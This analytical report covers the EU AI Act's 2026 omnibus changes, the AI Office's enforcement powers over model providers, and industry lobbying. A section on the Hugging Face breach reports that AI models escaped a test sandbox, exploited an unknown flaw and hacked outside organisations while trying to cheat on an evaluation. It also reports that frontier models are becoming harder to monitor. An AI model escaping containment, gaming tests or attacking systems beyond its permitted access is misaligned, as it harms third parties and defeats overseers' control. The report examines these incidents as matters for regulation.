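| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Commission and governments encourage it | Companies must support it, with no set level |
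| Small mid-caps | Treated like large companies | Some relief | Some relief |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | High-risk systems only, if strictly necessary | All systems and models, if necessary | All systems and models, if strictly necessary |
| Registering systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Abolished | Required, with fewer details |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | From 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
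| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

#### The AI Office's new territory

The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If Mistral sold a recruitment tool based on a Mistral model, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, but if a recruitment firm built its own tool on the same model, a national authority would supervise the tool. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

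Many governments had asked for more central supervision because they lacked money and experts, and Parliament had wanted it during the negotiations on the original Act. But governments also wanted to keep control of sensitive areas. The Council's negotiating position left law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions to national authorities, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. The final law has similar exceptions and adds one for critical infrastructure.

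For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question staff. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. For models, the Act lets it demand information and carry out evaluations, but not search offices. An investigation into a chatbot could therefore produce evidence about the model behind it. The AI Office could probably use that evidence in a case about the model, since the law lets it use the information for any purpose under the Act.

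The power to search applies only to premises in the EU. This makes Mistral, whose headquarters are in Paris, easier to inspect than a company that does its research in California, although the same rules bind both.

Governments asked the European Commission whether the AI Office would be independent enough for this work. The Commission answered that the Office did not have to meet the independence requirements for market surveillance authorities because it was not formally one. This may be legally correct, but it is not very reassuring when the Commission's own Scaleup Europe Fund has invested in Mistral. The Commission estimated that the extra work would take 53 staff, 15 of them moved from other jobs, compared with 117 if national authorities did it.

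#### Content, contracts and training

The Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Parliament and the Council shortened the proposed grace period for existing systems from six months to four. The grace period ended on 2 December 2026, the day the new ban on intimate images began to apply.

The simplification law made the Act stricter by adding this ban, which covers AI systems rather than models but still affects how companies train models. A company may not sell an image generator that foreseeably produces such images unless it has reasonable safeguards. The recitals mention cleaning the training data and training the system to refuse requests, which developers usually do while building the model.

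The law also added fines for suppliers that do not cooperate with makers of high-risk systems. A company that supplies an AI model for such a system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will provide. Once the rule applies, this should strengthen a small customer's position in negotiations with a company like OpenAI.

The law weakened but kept the duty on AI literacy, which means training staff to understand the systems they use. Over half of the companies that answered the Commission's survey said uncertainty about this duty had caused them extra costs. Estonia used the competitiveness argument to defend the duty, telling the Council that developing AI literacy was "necessary for competitiveness" and suggesting that companies be helped to meet the duty instead of having it removed.

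#### Relief for small mid-caps

Small mid-caps can now submit simpler documentation for high-risk systems, and they face lower maximum fines for breaking the rules on AI systems. The relief does not apply to Articles 53 and 55, and the law did not change the separate article that sets fines for model providers.

The Commission estimated that the simpler documentation would help 1,250 companies. It started with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% of them used AI, a third of those also developed it, and 10% of the developers had to meet the requirements. These assumptions give a much smaller number:

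38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.10 ≈ 520

The Commission seems to have left out the 41%. It expected savings of about €2,000 per high-risk system, or about €1 million in total if each company has one such system.

### A hiring tool between two sets of rules

In March 2025 the chairs of the code made discrimination an optional risk, arguing that other parts of the AI Act and other laws were better suited to it. This shifted the duty to deal with biased hiring from the code to the Act's high-risk rules for recruitment software, which were then due to start in August 2026, a year after the duties on models. The omnibus delayed those rules until 2027, lengthening the gap to 28 months.

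The recruitment firm in the earlier example uses software with a language model that ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. Under the high-risk rules, the firm would have to manage that risk, check its data for bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. It has none of these duties until December 2027. The Commission explained to governments that no system legally counts as high-risk before the postponed chapter applies. For the same reason, a rejected applicant cannot yet use the Act's right to an explanation of a decision.

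Under the code, the company that made the model can skip tests for discrimination if it concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk. The duty to cooperate with makers of high-risk systems would help the recruitment firm investigate the model's bias, but that duty is also in the postponed chapter. Until that chapter applies, the firm can rely only on the general information about the model that Article 53 guarantees.

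For some products, the delay could become permanent. The high-risk rules do not apply to systems on the market before the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The original Act had the same exception, but it now covers products launched up to December 2027 instead of August 2026. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

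This exception may matter less for software built on language models, because its makers often switch to newer models. Replacing the model could count as a significant change, especially if it alters how the tool ranks people. A company that rarely updates a simple scoring program would benefit more.

The applicant still has some protection. Anti-discrimination and data-protection law apply to the employer, and a model provider that signed the code may have to report a breach of fundamental-rights law. The omnibus also lets the recruitment firm and the model provider use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary. Without such data, it is hard to tell whether a model treats ethnic groups differently. But the law does not require anyone to use this permission, and a company that prefers not to test for bias can wait until December 2027.

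### Who got what they asked for?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with companies' lobbying papers. Its part on the AI Act covers three changes:

- **The delay.** The Computer & Communications Industry Association and DIGITALEUROPE wanted at least 12 months between the publication of standards or similar tools and the start of the rules. Meta wanted to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act.
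- **Registration.** DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems. Dot Europe, another association with large technology companies among its members, wanted to drop it for systems that their providers had judged not to be high-risk.
- **Sensitive data.** Google and the Information Technology Industry Council wanted companies to be able to use such data to correct bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models.

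The similarities are strong, especially on sensitive data. Google proposed extending Article 10(5) to all systems and general-purpose models, and the Commission replaced that paragraph with an article that does so. But the two groups published their comparison in January 2026, before Parliament and the Council had changed the proposal. The final law gave the industry associations less than the proposal did, because companies must still register the systems they consider exempt and can use sensitive data only when strictly necessary.

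The comparison also does not show that lobbying by large technology companies caused the delay. Businesses of all sizes and public authorities had complained about the missing standards, and Poland had promoted a pause months before the call for evidence. Lobbying is probably a better explanation for the proposal to abolish registration, which had little to do with late standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did not include replies from the companies or the Commission, but the Commission had defended the same changes to governments a month earlier. It said providers would still have to document why a system was exempt, and that authorities could demand this documentation, overrule the provider and impose fines. This contradicts the groups' claim that the change would remove "any possibility of public oversight". But an authority can only ask about a system it knows exists,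 and a public register is an obvious way to learn about such systems.

The Commission replied that its weaker test for using sensitive data, "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary", matched the EU's general data-protection law and that strong safeguards would remain. The two groups doubted that correcting bias justified collecting more data, citing research that found correction techniques often ineffective. Parliament and the Council reached a reasonable compromise, extending the permission to more companies but keeping the stricter test.

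Machine makers did better. In the call for evidence, some industries had asked for their own rules instead of the AI Act's general ones. The omnibus removed machinery from most of the Act and required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. If the Commission does this properly, the duties will move to another law without becoming weaker.

The requests on general-purpose models mostly failed. The Commission proposed neither the pause that Meta wanted nor a new threshold for systemic risk. Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations might have helped a company that hadn't asked for it, since Mistral's Large 4 would probably have fallen below it, while the largest American models probably would not. The clearest success was a new permission for companies to use sensitive data to detect bias in these models, though it did not remove any of their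 duties.

### Why these duties were spared

The duties on models had applied for more than three months when the Commission published its proposal, so delaying them would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the duty on AI literacy had applied for even longer and lawmakers weakened it anyway.

A better explanation is that the official reasons for the delay did not fit general-purpose models. Companies had no harmonised standards for models either, but they had the code, the Commission's guidelines and a template for the training summary. The Commission's proposal cited the code as a measure that had already made the rules clearer. The Commission also enforced these rules itself, so it did not have to wait for 27 governments to appoint authorities.

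The companies that sell models also had fewer allies. Thousands of European firms make or use systems that could count as high-risk, and many of them wanted more time. But few European firms train large models, and the best-known requests to relax the rules for those models came from American companies. Most of the largest developers had also signed the code, which made it harder to argue that compliance was impossible.

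The Commission had its own reasons to keep the duties. It wanted the AI Office to supervise more systems built on general-purpose models, which is easier when the Office can get information about the models. The US government's request to pause the Act may also have made it politically harder to relax the rules for American developers, although the Commission did not give this as a reason.

The competitiveness argument therefore helps explain why the Commission proposed an omnibus, but not why it chose to delay the rules it did. If the Commission had wanted to help European companies catch up in building models, the duties on models would have been an obvious place to start.

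### What was still pending in late 2026

The Commission had proposed a second omnibus in November 2025 to amend the EU's data laws. One of its articles would let companies use personal data to develop AI on the basis of their "legitimate interests", without first asking people for consent. The proposal would affect the data companies use to train general-purpose models, but it would not amend Articles 51 to 56.

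The Council had not settled its position by September 2026. Industry associations then asked governments, in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), to reinstate "a clear, binding legal basis for AI development". Their wording suggests that governments had removed or weakened the Commission's article in an earlier draft. Ireland, which held the Council presidency, was working on a new compromise.

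The Commission was also reviewing the combined effect of its digital laws, in a Digital Fitness Check, and said that more changes could follow in the second half of its term. It plans to evaluate the AI Act itself in 2029. In a reply to the EU's economic and social committee, the European Commission (2026) said that the delay to the high-risk rules "must remain clearly limited in time". But if the standards are still not ready in 2027, companies will be able to use the same argument to seek another delay.

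The threshold for systemic risk could change sooner, because the omnibus kept the Commission's power to amend it by delegated act, without a new law. Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The companies that failed to get a higher threshold through the omnibus can therefore keep asking for one.

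## Are the duties that survived being enforced?

The Commission has begun to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, but by early December 2026 the only step it had made public was asking questions. It had announced no formal investigation, fine, or order to change or withdraw a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. The cases could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

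### From a question to a fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over companies that provide models:

1. It can demand documents and information. Refusing to answer is enough for a fine, even if the company has broken no other rule, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, pointed out.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It adopted the detailed procedure on 20 July, including rules on access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model (Sorainen).
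3. It can order a company to comply with its duties or to reduce a risk, and it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market (RANE (2026)).
4. It can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)).

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission's strongest power is to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost a large developer more than a fine. But Europe's dependence on leading American models makes this power the hardest to use. If the Commission withdrew one of them, every European company that had built a product on it would have to find another model within weeks or stop selling the product.

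The Act also allows settlements. During talks with the AI Office, a company can offer to take specific measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic could plausibly end this way.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described its supervision before then as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He took the requests to mean that the AI Office now expected companies to have checked whether the rules covered them, prepared their documentation and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

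*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission listed only 22 signatories of the code in September, so it had probably questioned several companies that had not signed. This matters because a request for information can bind Meta and the Chinese developers, which the code can't do.

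The AI Office also opened three channels for outsiders, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can report a provider of an AI system that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot. People who work with providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider.

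The public complaint tool covers AI systems but not the models behind them, so a researcher who thinks a developer has tested its model badly has no dedicated channel unless she works with the company or builds on its model. The whistleblower tool is useful because the final code reduced the promise not to retaliate against workers to an example of good practice. But a secure reporting channel does not protect an engineer whose employer guesses that she made the report.

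### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They were trying to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had played the largest confirmed part.

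Days after the breach became public, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said that both developers had told them about the incidents before telling the public, Foo reported.

The AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. By 9 October it had asked both companies for information about the incidents (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

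Uuk reported that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

### Which duties applied?

The most relevant duty is Article 55's requirement to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Loss of control and cyberattacks are two of the four risks that every signatory of the code's safety chapter must treat as systemic, and the breach involved both. The Commission would have to show, with evidence beyond the breach itself, that OpenAI should have foreseen that a model might attack its way out of a test or that it should have contained the model better.

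The duty to report serious incidents may also apply. Under the code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that its model contributed to. OpenAI informed the Commission before the public, but this does not show that it met the deadline. The duty to protect models against cyberattack seems less relevant, because it concerns attacks on the model rather than attacks by it.

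All of this assumes the Act covered the tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Legal experts therefore questioned in October whether the Commission could act. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Whether the Commission can act probably depends on what OpenAI was doing with each model.

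The exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the model escaped, the company would have trouble relying on the exemption, even though the escape happened during a test.

The exemption applies more naturally to a model on its way to release, but it conflicts with the Commission's view that work on risk begins with the main training run. The code also commits signatories to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. One way to reconcile the exemption with the Commission's view is to treat the duties as enforceable on release, when the company has to show that it dealt with the risks properly during development. A dangerous test could then count against the company only if it released the model.

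**A model for internal use only.** This is the most difficult case, and OpenAI's report suggests that it is also the most important one. The debate about it began before the breach. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguished between testing a model and putting it to work inside the company. His argument runs as follows:

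1. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
2. A developer that gives its staff in Dublin an unreleased coding assistant has therefore put a system into service.
3. The Act's preamble treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into such a system.
4. The duties on models therefore apply, unless the company developed and uses the model solely for scientific research.

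The main objection is that the Act's article on scope mentions only "placing on the market" for models, not "putting into service" as it does for systems, so a company that never offers a model to anyone may have no duties under Chapter V. Apollo Research acknowledges this uncertainty. The law firm Weil advises that the Act generally leaves out purely internal models, except those that a company needs in order to offer a product or service and those that affect people's rights.

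Those two exceptions leave more room for enforcement than the general rule suggests. If OpenAI's engineers used the research model to build the next version of ChatGPT, the Commission could argue that it was essential to a product. Andrš (2026) concluded in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the Act excludes whatever they keep in-house. She also noted that AI systems that help build their successors often work only inside the company. If the Act excludes all internal models, it could miss some of the most capable ones while only their developers can see what they do.

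But the argument for covering internal models is much weaker for a model that OpenAI was only testing, because Pistillo himself says the Act doesn't cover testing that comes before internal use. The argument also requires a connection to the EU. Hugging Face is an American company, and a test in California is not "own use in the Union". The Act does cover systems whose output people use in the EU, although an attack on a European server would not be a typical example of such use. The Commission's question about where the incidents affected the EU may be partly meant to establish this connection.

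Timing would also complicate a fine. The duties had applied for almost a year when the models escaped, but the Commission could not fine providers until August. OpenAI could object to a fine for something it did in July. The Commission could avoid that objection by concentrating on what the company did from August onwards, and its November question about changed safety practices would help it do that.

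### How many people enforce the rules?

The AI Office had 145 staff in late July, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 38 worked in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety team range from 36 in late July to about 40 in September. Even if everyone in both teams worked on models, there would be only about two people for each company that received a request in August.

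The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, but many of them may not involve work on models. The Commission estimated that its added supervision of AI systems would need 53 staff, including 15 moved from other jobs, which leaves 38 new posts. If these are the same 38 posts, the AI Office will grow by a quarter without adding anyone to check how OpenAI or Google tests its models.

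Given the small numbers, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. This makes sense, because one careful evaluation of a frontier model probably does more for safety than thirty reviews of paperwork. The Office can also consult the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts, but they are advisers and do not replace full-time investigators.

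### Is the Commission too slow?

Axel Voss, the German conservative, said after the incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. He thought the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Voss belongs to the same party as Ursula von der Leyen, so she cannot easily dismiss his criticism as coming from the opposition.

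Researchers and civil society groups had asked the Commission in July to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind their letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The signatories of the November open letter to the European Council wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies report about their computing power and test results.

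The Commission told Soares it would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Virkkunen sounded firmer in October, saying that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and that the Commission would take "all necessary steps" to ensure compliance.

The record so far supports a milder criticism than Voss's, that enforcement may be too slow. The Commission sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its powers, during the Brussels summer break. If it opens formal cases in December, it will have taken about four months, roughly as long as it took to open its first case under the EU's law on online platforms, against X in 2023. It took two more years to fine X. A similar delay would be a bigger problem for AI, because the models under investigation would be long out of date by the time of the decision.

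The Commission also has a legal reason to be cautious, because it does not yet know how the Court of Justice will interpret the exemption for testing. If it lost its first case on that point, developers could treat their internal work as outside the Commission's authority. This justifies preparing the Hugging Face case carefully, but it does not justify delaying evaluations of models that are clearly on the European market.

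### Fear of falling behind, or of Washington

The competitiveness argument barely changed Articles 53 and 55 in 2026. It may have had more effect on how actively the Commission enforces them. Uuk reported that *The New York Times*, drawing on more than 20 interviews, found in September that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, partly because of the economic and geopolitical harm this could cause if other countries did not follow.

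The American threat is easier to document. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same reaction. But the Google decision shows that the Commission sometimes fines American companies even when it expects retaliation.

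It is harder to show that fear about competitiveness caused the staff shortage. EU institutions often have tight budgets, and people who can evaluate frontier models earn far more at the companies that build them. The Commission has also asked for more posts, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted weak enforcement. The fear is more likely to have made the Commission cautious, although outsiders would find it difficult to distinguish that caution from careful legal preparation.

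A better test will come if the Commission finds that a company with a model on the market has clearly broken the rules. It would then be hard to blame doubts about the law for a decision not to act. If the Commission demands less from Mistral than from an American provider with a similar model, that would also suggest the competitiveness argument had succeeded in enforcement after mostly failing to shape the law.

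### Sovereignty after the hacks

The hacks strengthened one version of the sovereignty argument, which is that foreign models can harm Europe even if it never buys them. The open letter's signatories said that AI systems had attacked European IT systems during the year's incidents. Better containment at OpenAI might have prevented this, but a European alternative to ChatGPT would not have.

The Commission was using its new powers as leverage before the breach. In the spring, Anthropic faced pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it received that access, if needed, once the powers took effect, IAPP reported. By then OpenAI had given the Commission access to one of its new models, while Anthropic had just declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because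 the invitation came at short notice. Access depended on each company's goodwill until August, when the Commission gained the power to require it.

Some European businesses also wanted a stronger response. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face breach with "silence". The complaint is notable because others had argued for lighter rules on behalf of such companies. Most of the other critics, including Voss and the organisations behind the open letter, already wanted firm rules before the incidents, so their statements are weaker evidence that opinion has changed.

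In September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic responded with a familiar push for industry-led safety standards and more coordination on the pace of development, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Industry standards could help the AI Office, which needs better testing methods. But they would be a poor substitute for enforcement after incidents in which the companies' own precautions failed.

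Members of the European Parliament have also returned to liability. Some proposed new provisions to fill gaps in the Act, and Brando Benifei discussed the case for a new approach with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Clear liability rules would be especially useful if courts decide that the Act does not cover testing, because an organisation hacked by an escaped model needs compensation whether or not the developer had released the model.

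The Commission has been bolder internationally than at home. In September von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission and the leaders of 21 countries also called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. International rules would protect Europe from models that it cannot regulate alone. They would also answer the competitiveness argument, since American and Chinese developers would have to do the same compliance work as European ones wherever they sold their models.

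The United States is the main obstacle to an international agreement. Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Virkkunen replied that innovation depends on trust and that good regulation builds trust. She has pursued an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, but that it would take time.

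## How much access did companies have, and does it show influence?

Technology companies met the officials and lawmakers behind these rules far more often than civil society groups did, and developers of large models had their own workshops with the code's chairs. This gave them more chances to get what they wanted, but some of their biggest requests failed while their lobbying budgets were at a record high. Comparing specific requests with changes to the rules is therefore a better way to find influence than counting meetings.

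### Meetings in Brussels

The most quoted figures cover 2023, when lawmakers were negotiating the duties on models. The last row of the table covers the 2025 call for evidence on simplification, for comparison.

| Record | Total | Industry | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials' meetings on AI, 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |
| Members of Parliament's declared meetings on AI, 2023 | 277 | 185 (67%) | About 10% |
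| Members of Parliament's declared meetings on AI, 2019–2022 | – | 56% | 13% |
| Responses to the call for evidence, 2025 | 512 | 63% | 9% |

Corporate Europe Observatory compiled the first three rows. For Parliament, it used data that Parltrack, a database on the institution's work, had collected by 12 October 2023. Members had declared 12,924 meetings that year. The group selected the roughly 2% that mentioned AI, in any language, in the title or related-matters field. It then used public information to sort the lobbyists into categories, and left the category blank when it found no information.

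The method is clear, but it misses some relevant meetings and includes some irrelevant ones. It leaves out a meeting labelled "digital policy" even if the lobbyist talked only about foundation models, but it may count a meeting on police use of facial recognition. The Parliament data also end a month before France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for models, and neither count covers lobbying of national governments.

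Companies should have a large share of the meetings, because most of the organisations that must follow these rules are companies. The call for evidence gives a rough idea of how large that share should be, since anyone could respond. Businesses sent 63% of the responses, close to their share of members' meetings in 2023. Their share of senior Commission officials' meetings was much higher. Google alone had ten of those meetings, almost as many as all civil society groups combined.

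The timing of the meetings shows that companies were reacting to Parliament's work on the law. Members of Parliament declared 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, more than in any other month, just as their lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Only 52 of the 277 meetings took place after Parliament's vote in June. Lobbyists then turned to the Commission, whose meetings on AI peaked in June and July. But lawmakers who have just made a controversial proposal also have good reason to hear objections, so the increase in meetings does not show whether companies persuaded them.

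Companies had privileged access even before the Commission proposed the Act. In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group on AI ethics, and SOMO reports that 37 of the 56 experts represented the technology industry. One member, the ethics professor Thomas Metzinger, proposed a ban on AI that people can no longer understand or control, but Corporate Europe Observatory says the group did not take him seriously. SOMO blames the group's membership for the Commission's decision to regulate AI like a product. But the Commission had another obvious reason to do so, since the EU had regulated products this way for decades.

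More recent counts are hard to compare with those of 2023 because new rules have since required the Commission to record the meetings of mid-level officials too, which could account for some of the apparent sharp increase. Large technology companies had 146 meetings with Commission officials in the first half of 2025, 58 of them on AI, according to *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025). Amazon had the most meetings with the Commission. It also had 49 with members of Parliament, even though Parliament had withdrawn the entry badges of Amazon's lobbyists in 2024.

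### From €97 million to €151 million

The digital industry spent €97 million a year lobbying the EU in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated these totals from the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations declare their own lobbying costs.

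Spending rose by 56% in four years, but several things make the increase look larger than it was. Consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly a fifth over the same period. The number of digital organisations in the register also grew, from 565 in 2023 to 733 in 2025, so the average budget hardly changed:

€113 million ÷ 565 ≈ €200,000

€151 million ÷ 733 ≈ €206,000

Some of the new entries were AI companies that had recently started lobbying in Brussels, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. But Marinescu also attributes part of the growth to the new transparency rules. If those rules made existing lobbyists register, some of the added spending began before it was registered.

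Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* that the ten biggest corporate lobbying budgets totalled €49 million in 2025, up from €40 million two years earlier. Amazon's budget grew by more than €4 million, and Microsoft's and Meta's by about €2 million each.

These spending figures cover every EU law that affects the industry, including those on online platforms, competition and data protection, so they don't show how much was spent on the AI Act alone. The top ten also includes the telecoms company Telefónica and the chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm. AI came up in 40% of the large technology companies' meetings with the Commission in early 2025, so it was a priority, but most of those discussions may have been about parts of AI policy other than the duties on models.

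Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (2026) gives a newer figure of €73 million for 2026. The study behind it includes only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year (LobbyControl, 2026), so the figure does not mean that spending has halved. By the study's measure, large technology companies spent nearly 60% more than in 2020, and more than banks, which spent €66.7 million.

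### What the Commission asked before the drafting began

On 30 July 2024, two months before the experts started work on the code, the Commission opened a public consultation on general-purpose AI, which received 427 submissions. Respondents could comment on transparency, copyright, and how companies should identify, assess and reduce systemic risks.

These submissions would be the best record of what companies and their critics wanted on safety before either had seen a draft. They could show, for example, whether developers opposed compulsory outside testing from the start or only after reading the chairs' version. But they are hard to get. In December 2025, a researcher studying participation in the code asked the Commission for the safety submissions and other records. Two months later, the Commission proposed limiting the whole request to 15 documents.

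The Commission's records also show that general responses fell from 354 on the first draft to 229 on the second and 158 on the third. These figures overstate the drop in participation, since people could also comment on later drafts through separate forms for individual working groups. Still, the drop is consistent with small organisations' complaint that they could not keep up.

### Workshops for model developers

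The drafting of the code had about 1,000 participants, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted nearly 400 organisations among them. Companies that develop models could also attend separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the invited companies, almost half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral was among the European companies.

The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though some participants said it occasionally avoided controversial ones. During a meeting, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. The secretary-general of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on the screen so she could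 look for allies afterwards.

Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. But the final text made bigger changes, adding deadlines for incident reports and reducing protection for whistleblowers, so the last round was still worth influencing.

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the numbers, since developers made up a little over 30 of almost 400 organisations, or about 8%. A group that small could easily lose in meetings where the most popular questions win. But the developers did not depend on those meetings, because they could talk to the chairs directly.

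Direct talks were also reasonable, because a code on testing frontier models needs information that few people outside the companies have, such as how long an evaluation takes or how a company can give outsiders access without exposing the model to theft. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, which campaigns for firm rules, called the arrangement a possible compromise. The Commission gave developers direct access, but it also included civil society groups, which the AI Act did not require.

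The better objection is that nobody else could check what the developers said. Participants said the AI Office promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops but did not. For example, companies told the chairs that there were too few qualified outside testers. Research organisations that do such testing could have confirmed or disputed this if they had known about it in time.

The Commission denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had used the same channels, Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to believe, because the process included workshops that were only for developers. The Commission would have been more convincing if it had defended the workshops instead of denying that they gave developers an advantage.

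Reporters Without Borders gave up and left the process, while others stayed because they feared that the code would become even weaker without them. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The council, which represents writers, had seen the process first-hand as a participant, but it also had a strong interest in the result because its members want developers to pay for using their books.

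### The consultants

The Commission hired three outside organisations to help the AI Office run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the code would cover:

- **Wavestone** helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the code. It was also a partner of Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses.
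- **Intellera** had belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- **CEPS** had Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings, handled communications, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The last task is the most sensitive because a summary of hundreds of responses can make an objection look common or rare. Corporate Europe Observatory offered no example of a biased summary, and finding one would require comparing the summaries with the original responses.

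Such ties do not always determine what an organisation says. CEPS researchers had publicly disputed the estimate that the AI Act would cost €31 billion, a figure that suited the companies opposing the law. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the group that ties to companies are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the consultants' work. He thought it was important to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone declined to say which tasks it had performed, and the other two did not reply.

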